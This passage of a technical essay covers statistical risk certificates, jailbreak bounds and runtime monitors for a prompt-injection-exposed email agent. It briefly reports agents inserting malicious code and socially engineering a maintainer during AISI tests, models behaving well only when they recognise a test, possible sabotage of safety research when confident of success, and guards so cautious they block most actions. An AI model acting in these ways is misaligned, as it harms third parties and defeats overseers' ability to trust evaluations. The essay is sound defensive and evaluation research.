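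The developer can still get a certificate from the trained attacker by freezing it together with the agent. The frozen attacker then writes one new attack for each of 10,000 newly drawn scenarios, without learning from one scenario to the next. The pairs of scenarios and attacks are therefore independent, and if 2% of the attacks succeed, the held-out limit on that attacker's average success rate is 2.4%. To choose among many agents on the same sample, the developer can have the frozen attacker write its attacks without access to any of the candidates. All candidates then share one sample, but the attacks are weaker. Alternatively, the developer can make a fixed attack program part of the loss and run it separately against each candidate, because an attack tuned to one agent may be harmless to another.

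## From the certified distribution to deployment

The bound from a frozen attacker applies to emails like the ones that attacker writes. After deployment, the mix of mail changes, attackers who failed once try again, and the operator installs updates. A developer can correct for some of these changes with a short calculation, but others require a new test.

### When the mail changes

Let D be the distribution of scenarios in the test and D′ the distribution after deployment. Write m(x) for the agent's expected loss on scenario x, a number between 0 and 1. The risk in the test is R = sum over x of D(x) · m(x), and the risk in deployment, R′, is the same sum with D′ in place of D. Subtracting gives

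R′ − R = sum over x of (D′(x) − D(x)) · m(x)

The right-hand side is largest if the agent always fails on scenarios that have become more common and never fails on the others. It then equals the total variation distance TV between D and D′, so

R′ ≤ R + TV

Another correction uses the largest density ratio ρ, which means that no scenario is more than ρ times as probable under D′ as under D. Replacing D′(x) with ρ · D(x) can only increase the sum, so

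R′ ≤ ρ · R

For the email agent with a certified risk of 4.8%, a total variation distance of 10% gives a limit of 14.8%. Multiplying by a density ratio of 10 gives 48%, and a ratio of 21 gives 101%, which is vacuous. If the test distribution could never have produced some type of attack, the ratio is infinite and the multiplication gives no limit. The additive correction still works if the developer knows how common the new attack is, but the attacker decides that. If the attack makes up 3% of the deployed mail and the rest is unchanged, the limit is 7.8%.

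Either correction can be tighter, depending on the shift. Suppose phishing rises from 1% of the mail to 10%, while the distribution of emails within the phishing and non-phishing groups stays the same. The distance is 9% and the ratio is 10, so the additive limit is 13.8% and the multiplicative limit is 48%. If instead personal mail rises from 50% to 75%, the distance is 25% and the ratio is 1.5, so the additive limit is 29.8% and the multiplicative limit is 7.2%. Both limits are valid, so the developer can use the smaller one. To estimate the shift, the developer needs a sample of deployed mail sorted by type but doesn't need to label failures.

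Testing each type separately removes the need to estimate how often each type occurs in deployment. With ten types, 1,000 held-out scenarios of each and a tenth of δ for each test, an observed failure rate of 2% on every type gives each a limit of 3.8%. Any mixture of the ten types therefore has a risk of at most 3.8%. A single held-out test on all 10,000 scenarios gives a tighter limit of 2.4%, but it applies only to the proportions in the test. Neither limit is guaranteed to hold if the phishing emails themselves change.

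### Repeated attempts

An attacker who sends 50 emails needs only one to work. If each email is an independent draw from the test distribution and the agent's risk is exactly 4.8%, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.952⁵⁰, or about 91%.

The attacker can also send the same email 50 times and rely on the randomness of token sampling. Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a given scenario in one run. It fails at least once in N independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. As a function of p this curve is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

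average of [1 − (1 − p)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^N

The two sides are equal if every scenario has the same p, so 91% is the worst case for a risk of 4.8%. In the best case, the agent always obeys in 4.8% of scenarios and never obeys in the rest, so repeating an email doesn't help the attacker. The table shows these extremes and two cases in between, where p varies across scenarios according to a Beta distribution, a standard choice for modeling unknown probabilities.

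| How p varies across scenarios | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% in every scenario | 4.8% | 39% | 91% | 100% |
| Beta(0.48, 9.52) | 4.8% | 30% | 59% | 89% |
| Beta(0.048, 0.952) | 4.8% | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| 100% in some scenarios, 0% in the rest | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to predict how often an attacker succeeds with many tries. They attack each harmful request n times, fit the distribution's two parameters to the counts, and extrapolate. If s is the share of requests on which at least one of the n tries succeeded, and a is the first Beta parameter, their prediction for N tries is

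1 − (1 − s) · (n/N)^a

If the success rate within 100 tries is 60% and a = 0.4, the predicted rate within 1,000 tries is 84%. In experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple changes to the text succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on a single try, but more often by the fifteenth. A developer who compares attacks or agents on single tries may therefore choose the wrong one.

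The extrapolation is a forecast with no guarantee. It depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero, and 100 tries give little information about a request that succeeds once in 10,000. Feng and colleagues also note that the parameters were fitted to one set of requests and may differ for another.

Published figures for a real model fall between the extremes. Anthropic's system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives results by number of attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, at least one of the 200 would almost always have succeeded. In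 a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If those 200 were the whole sample, the agent could still fail on up to 1.5% of attempts. For the newer Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the lowest score so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

A developer who wants a certificate for 50 tries can build all 50 tries into the loss, as with the robust loss. The loss is 1 if at least one of 50 runs of a scenario fails, and n is still the number of scenarios. The certificate covers an attacker who repeats the same email, but not one who rewords it after each failure.

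### Why an average says little about rare prompts

The density ratio also matters for jailbreaking. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) applies a PAC-Bayesian bound to language model pretraining. It splits each prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, the wording around it. The loss is the total variation distance between the model's answers and those of a "world" distribution that the model is supposed to imitate.

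Suppose a share h of the prompts concerns harmful concepts. The loss on the other prompts cannot be negative, so h times the average loss on harmful prompts is at most the overall loss. Dividing by h gives their result:

average loss on harmful prompts ≤ (empirical loss + penalty) / h

This is the density ratio correction with ρ = 1/h, where h is the share of prompts that are harmful. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, an overall limit of 4.8% becomes 4,800% on the harmful ones. The bound restricts the model's behaviour on harmful prompts only if their share is larger than the overall limit.

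Even a tight bound of this kind would not show that the model is safe. A model with a small loss closely imitates the world distribution, in which harmful prompts are followed by harmful text. Su and colleagues use the bound to argue that a well-trained model can produce such text too. But when harmful prompts are rare, the bound does not support a conclusion either way.

The bound is also hard to evaluate because computing the empirical loss requires the world distribution, which is unknown. Su and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous because they estimate that distinct prompts far outnumber the model's parameters. This requires short prompts, since a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens contains only 1.2 billion passages of 1,000 tokens, far fewer than the parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model.

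Their better-known result is that jailbreaks remain possible after safety training. For a harmful concept with k possible answers, a model's probabilities for these answers form a point in a simplex, the set of all lists of k non-negative numbers that add up to one. The point is in the harmful zone if the harmful answers together have at least some small probability. The theorem assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that an attacker can move the point a distance ε towards the harmful zone by rewording the query. For a model drawn at random from the posterior, a jailbreak then exists with probability at least

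1 − γ · v

Here v is an upper bound on the share of the simplex that lies more than ε from the harmful zone. This bound shrinks as the attacker gets stronger or the number of harmful answers grows. The factor γ measures how densely safety training has concentrated models in this safe region, compared with a uniform distribution over the simplex.

Suppose v is one in a million. If the models are spread evenly, γ is 1 and a jailbreak exists for at least 99.9999% of them. But if training has moved every model into the very safe region, γ is at least a million and the theorem's lower bound on that share is zero or less. The theorem therefore can't show that jailbreaks are unavoidable when safety training has concentrated the models strongly enough in that region. Experiments are needed to find out how far an attacker can move a real model.

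The assumption that harmful answers remain possible has some support, since Su and colleagues cite experiments that extracted such answers from safety-trained models by changing the decoding settings. But the theorem assumes fixed decoding settings, and a setting that discards improbable tokens may remove some answers entirely. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework may not cover multi-turn conversations, which makes it a poor fit for an agent that alternates between reading and acting.

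The reference model used in training from human feedback may itself give harmful answers. The analysis therefore led Su and colleagues to change that model's prompt to ask for a safe answer whenever the user's prompt was harmful. On the HarmBench test set, the average success rate of eleven types of attack fell only from 42.0% to 37.0%. On 100 prompts from AdvBench, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%, while a score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

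### Updates that void a certificate

A certificate covers one policy, and that policy can change without the operator noticing. A supplier may update the weights without changing the model name, or someone may add a sentence to the system prompt, raise the sampling temperature or connect the agent to a calendar. Each of these changes produces a new policy, and nobody has measured how often it fails.

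The developer can sometimes reuse the same 10,000 scenarios for a new policy. McAllester's bound holds for every posterior at once, so if the prior already gave weight to the new policy, the developer can run that policy on the scenarios and compute a new limit. This works for a switch between system prompts listed before the test, but not for a base model released after the test, which may have learned from the scenarios, or for a new tool that brings in material the scenarios did not contain.

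Updating an agent also voids the certificate of the judge that evaluates it. The certificate covers the outputs of one agent, and changing that agent's weights, decoding or system prompt changes the distribution of cases the judge evaluates. According to Lamb and colleagues, recomputing the certificate for an unchanged judge takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution.

Frequent updates also make it more likely that at least one sample will be misleading. With twelve certificates a year at δ = 0.05, the expected number of false certificates could be as high as 0.6. Dividing δ by twelve keeps the probability of any false certificate in the year below 5% and raises the email agent's held-out limit only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

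### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose the agent recognises a share q of the test episodes and behaves perfectly in them, while in the others it behaves as it would in deployment. If recognition does not depend on how dangerous the scenario is, the risk in the test is (1 − q) times the risk in deployment, so

deployment risk = test risk / (1 − q)

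If the certified test risk is 4.8%, the upper bound on deployment risk is 9.6% when the agent recognises half of the test episodes and 48% when it recognises 90%. The bound is vacuous when the agent recognises more than about 95%. A larger sample of test episodes does not help, because the agent recognises the same share of the new ones.

The way a test is set up can also change how a model behaves. In *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Dunton (August 2026) reported that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and had created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, without an apparent solution, and said this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It had also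 not realised that models with alignment training needed an explicit instruction to avoid social engineering. A certificate from solvable tasks would not have covered these episodes, and a loss that recorded only task completion would have missed the harm.

Comparing models on the same scenario does not show how they would behave in deployment. Suppose a newer model attacks less often than an older one, but its outputs also mention more often that it is in a test. We cannot tell from the attack rate alone whether the newer model behaves better or recognises tests more often.

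Hidden intentions cause the same difficulty. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. They caution that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that their method might not catch this. If the model is never that confident in the test scenarios but sometimes is in deployment, the density ratio is infinite.

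### Disasters too rare to appear in a test

For some failures, such as sending a company's entire archive to an attacker, an operator may want a risk below one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3 million held-out episodes without a single failure. One failure raises the required number to about 4.7 million. With a PAC-Bayesian bound and a divergence of 100 nats, the developer would need about 113 million episodes. At ten cents an episode, even the held-out test would cost $300,000, and the operator would have to repeat it after every update.

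Very small limits are also sensitive to changes in the distribution of mail. If the distribution shifts by a total variation distance of 0.1%, a limit of one in a million rises to about one in a thousand.

Knowing where disasters can happen reduces the number of test episodes needed. Suppose the agent can send the archive only in scenarios that give it administrator access, and these make up one scenario in 1,000. About 3,000 failure-free episodes with administrator access then limit the risk in those scenarios to 0.1% and the overall risk to one in a million. This result assumes that the agent cannot send the archive in any other scenario, which has to be established from the design of the access controls. Under the same assumption, removing administrator access altogether would eliminate the risk without any test episodes.

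### An agent and a judge together

Many operators put a judge between the agent and the outside world, so that harm occurs only if the agent fails and the judge misses the failure. In other systems one failure is enough, for example when an agent relies on a payment tool that can itself send money to the wrong account. If an agent fails in 4.8% of episodes and a second component fails in 10%, those two rates alone determine only a range for the harm rate.

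| Harm occurs when | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components fail | 0% | 0.48% | 4.8% |
| Either component fails | 14.8% | 14.3% | 10% |

If harm requires two failures, positive correlation between them makes harm more likely, and assuming independence can underestimate its probability by a factor of ten. If either failure is enough, positive correlation makes harm less likely, and the same assumption slightly overestimates its probability. An agent and a judge built on the same base model probably share weaknesses, and an attacker can write an email meant to deceive both.

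A published error rate for the judge may not help. The certificates of Lamb and colleagues count false alarms as well as misses. An upper bound of 22.6% on wrong verdicts adds nothing when the agent alone fails in at most 4.8% of episodes.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine guarantees for a whole system. In its example, a robot in a care home has to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. An operational layer then checks that the robot is certified for the conditions, and a functional layer controls its movements. The system counts as safe only if all three layers work, so a failure in any one is enough for harm.

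One example assumes success probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers. The failure rates add up to 23%, so the system is safe with probability at least 77%, however the failures are correlated. If each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time and all three fail together 0.4% of the time, the exact probability is 82.6%.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound that adds the three pairwise rates to the 77%. The result, 83.0%, is not a lower bound because it exceeds the exact value of 82.6%. The formula does not subtract the 0.4% of cases in which all three layers fail. Adding only two of the three pairwise rates always gives a valid lower bound, here 81%. Their other exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities and gives 85.7%, because they chose the conditional probabilities of 94% and 96% separately from the failure rates. The values consistent with those rates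 are about 91.6% and 94.9%, which also give 82.6%.

If harm in the same example required all three layers to fail, independent failures would cause it in 0.04% of cases, a tenth of the 0.4% in which all three fail together in the example. Bensalem and colleagues write that correlated failures make their bounds pessimistic but valid. This is true of their architecture, where one layer's failure is enough to cause harm, but an operator who adds layers as backups should expect correlated failures to make the risk higher than a calculation assuming independence would predict.

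They name three obstacles to computing such guarantees from real agents. The steps in an agent's log depend on one another, the uncertainty grows as estimates from several layers are combined, and layers that share a language model can fail together. Counting independent episodes instead of steps removes much of the first obstacle for an agent that restarts between tasks. The other two remain if the developer tests each layer separately. The developer also has to estimate all the probabilities again for each new model.

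Testing the complete system avoids the need to combine separate guarantees for each layer. Suppose the email agent obeys hidden instructions in 200 of 10,000 held-out episodes and the judge misses 40 of those 200. The developer counts 40 harmful episodes and gets an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful episodes, which already accounts for any correlation between the agent's failures and the judge's. Separate guarantees are useful mainly for finding out which layer failed, or for reusing a layer in another system.

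### Checking each action at run time

A certificate bounds an average, so an operator cannot use it to determine whether the next action is safe. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guard that estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guard assigns a prior weight to each theory in a list of theories about how the world works, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so here the posterior does express belief.

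The guard does not know which theory is true, but it can limit how far the true one falls. Under the true theory, the inverse of that theory's weight never increases on average. By an extension of Markov's inequality, it therefore has a probability of at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. For theory i with current weight w_i and predicted harm probability h_i, this gives

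true probability of harm ≤ (largest w_i · h_i) / (δ · prior weight of the true theory)

With a prior weight of 1/1,000 and δ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.00005. One theory with a weight of 1% that predicts a 1% chance of harm is then enough to raise the limit to 200%. A tighter version ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If c is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the highest prediction among the theories kept is a valid limit. This limit never exceeds 100%, but one improbable theory can still be enough to block an action.

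Bengio and colleagues tested this on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and an explosion ends the game if the reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally weighted theories of the reward rule, so a 95% guarantee needs a c below about 0.00005. With c close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With c close to 1, the guard rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, which has no such guarantee.

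The risk allowed for each action also adds up over a task. If every action has a 10% chance of harm, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once, so a guard for a long task needs a per-action threshold much lower than the operator's tolerance for the whole task.

The assumptions differ from those of a PAC-Bayesian certificate. The guard's data need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution, which suits an agent in a changing world. But the true theory must be on the list and the guard must compute the weights accurately, whereas a PAC-Bayesian bound needs no theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues name computing the weights among their open problems, along with excessive caution and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the guard's estimates.

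*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that already runs on agents. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It builds a Markov chain from recorded runs by estimating how often one combination of facts follows another. During a task, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

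In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini acted unsafely 40.6% of the time without the monitor and completed 59.4% of the tasks. With a 90% threshold and a rule that stopped the agent at any warning, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. When the agent was warned and allowed to continue, it acted unsafely 14.1% of the time and completed 47.7% of the tasks, which is a better compromise for most uses.

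The monitor comes with a PAC guarantee, but the tested versions did not meet its conditions. The household monitors would have needed between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs per task to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30, and say they aimed to test the models' usefulness, not to certify them. Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the next state depends only on the current yes-or-no facts. This assumption may fail for an email agent that read a hidden instruction an hour ago, because its current facts may be the same as those of an agent that never read it.

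In driving simulations, the monitor warned of every violation, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. The 38.7-second warning came with the threshold at 70%, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe test scenario. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its longest warning was 15.8 seconds.

A developer can still certify an agent that has such a monitor, because the agent and a fixed monitor together form one policy. A held-out test on 10,000 episodes gives the usual limit on the failure rate even if the monitor's probabilities are wrong. The developer should also certify task completion, since a monitor can lower the failure rate by stopping the agent from finishing most of its tasks.
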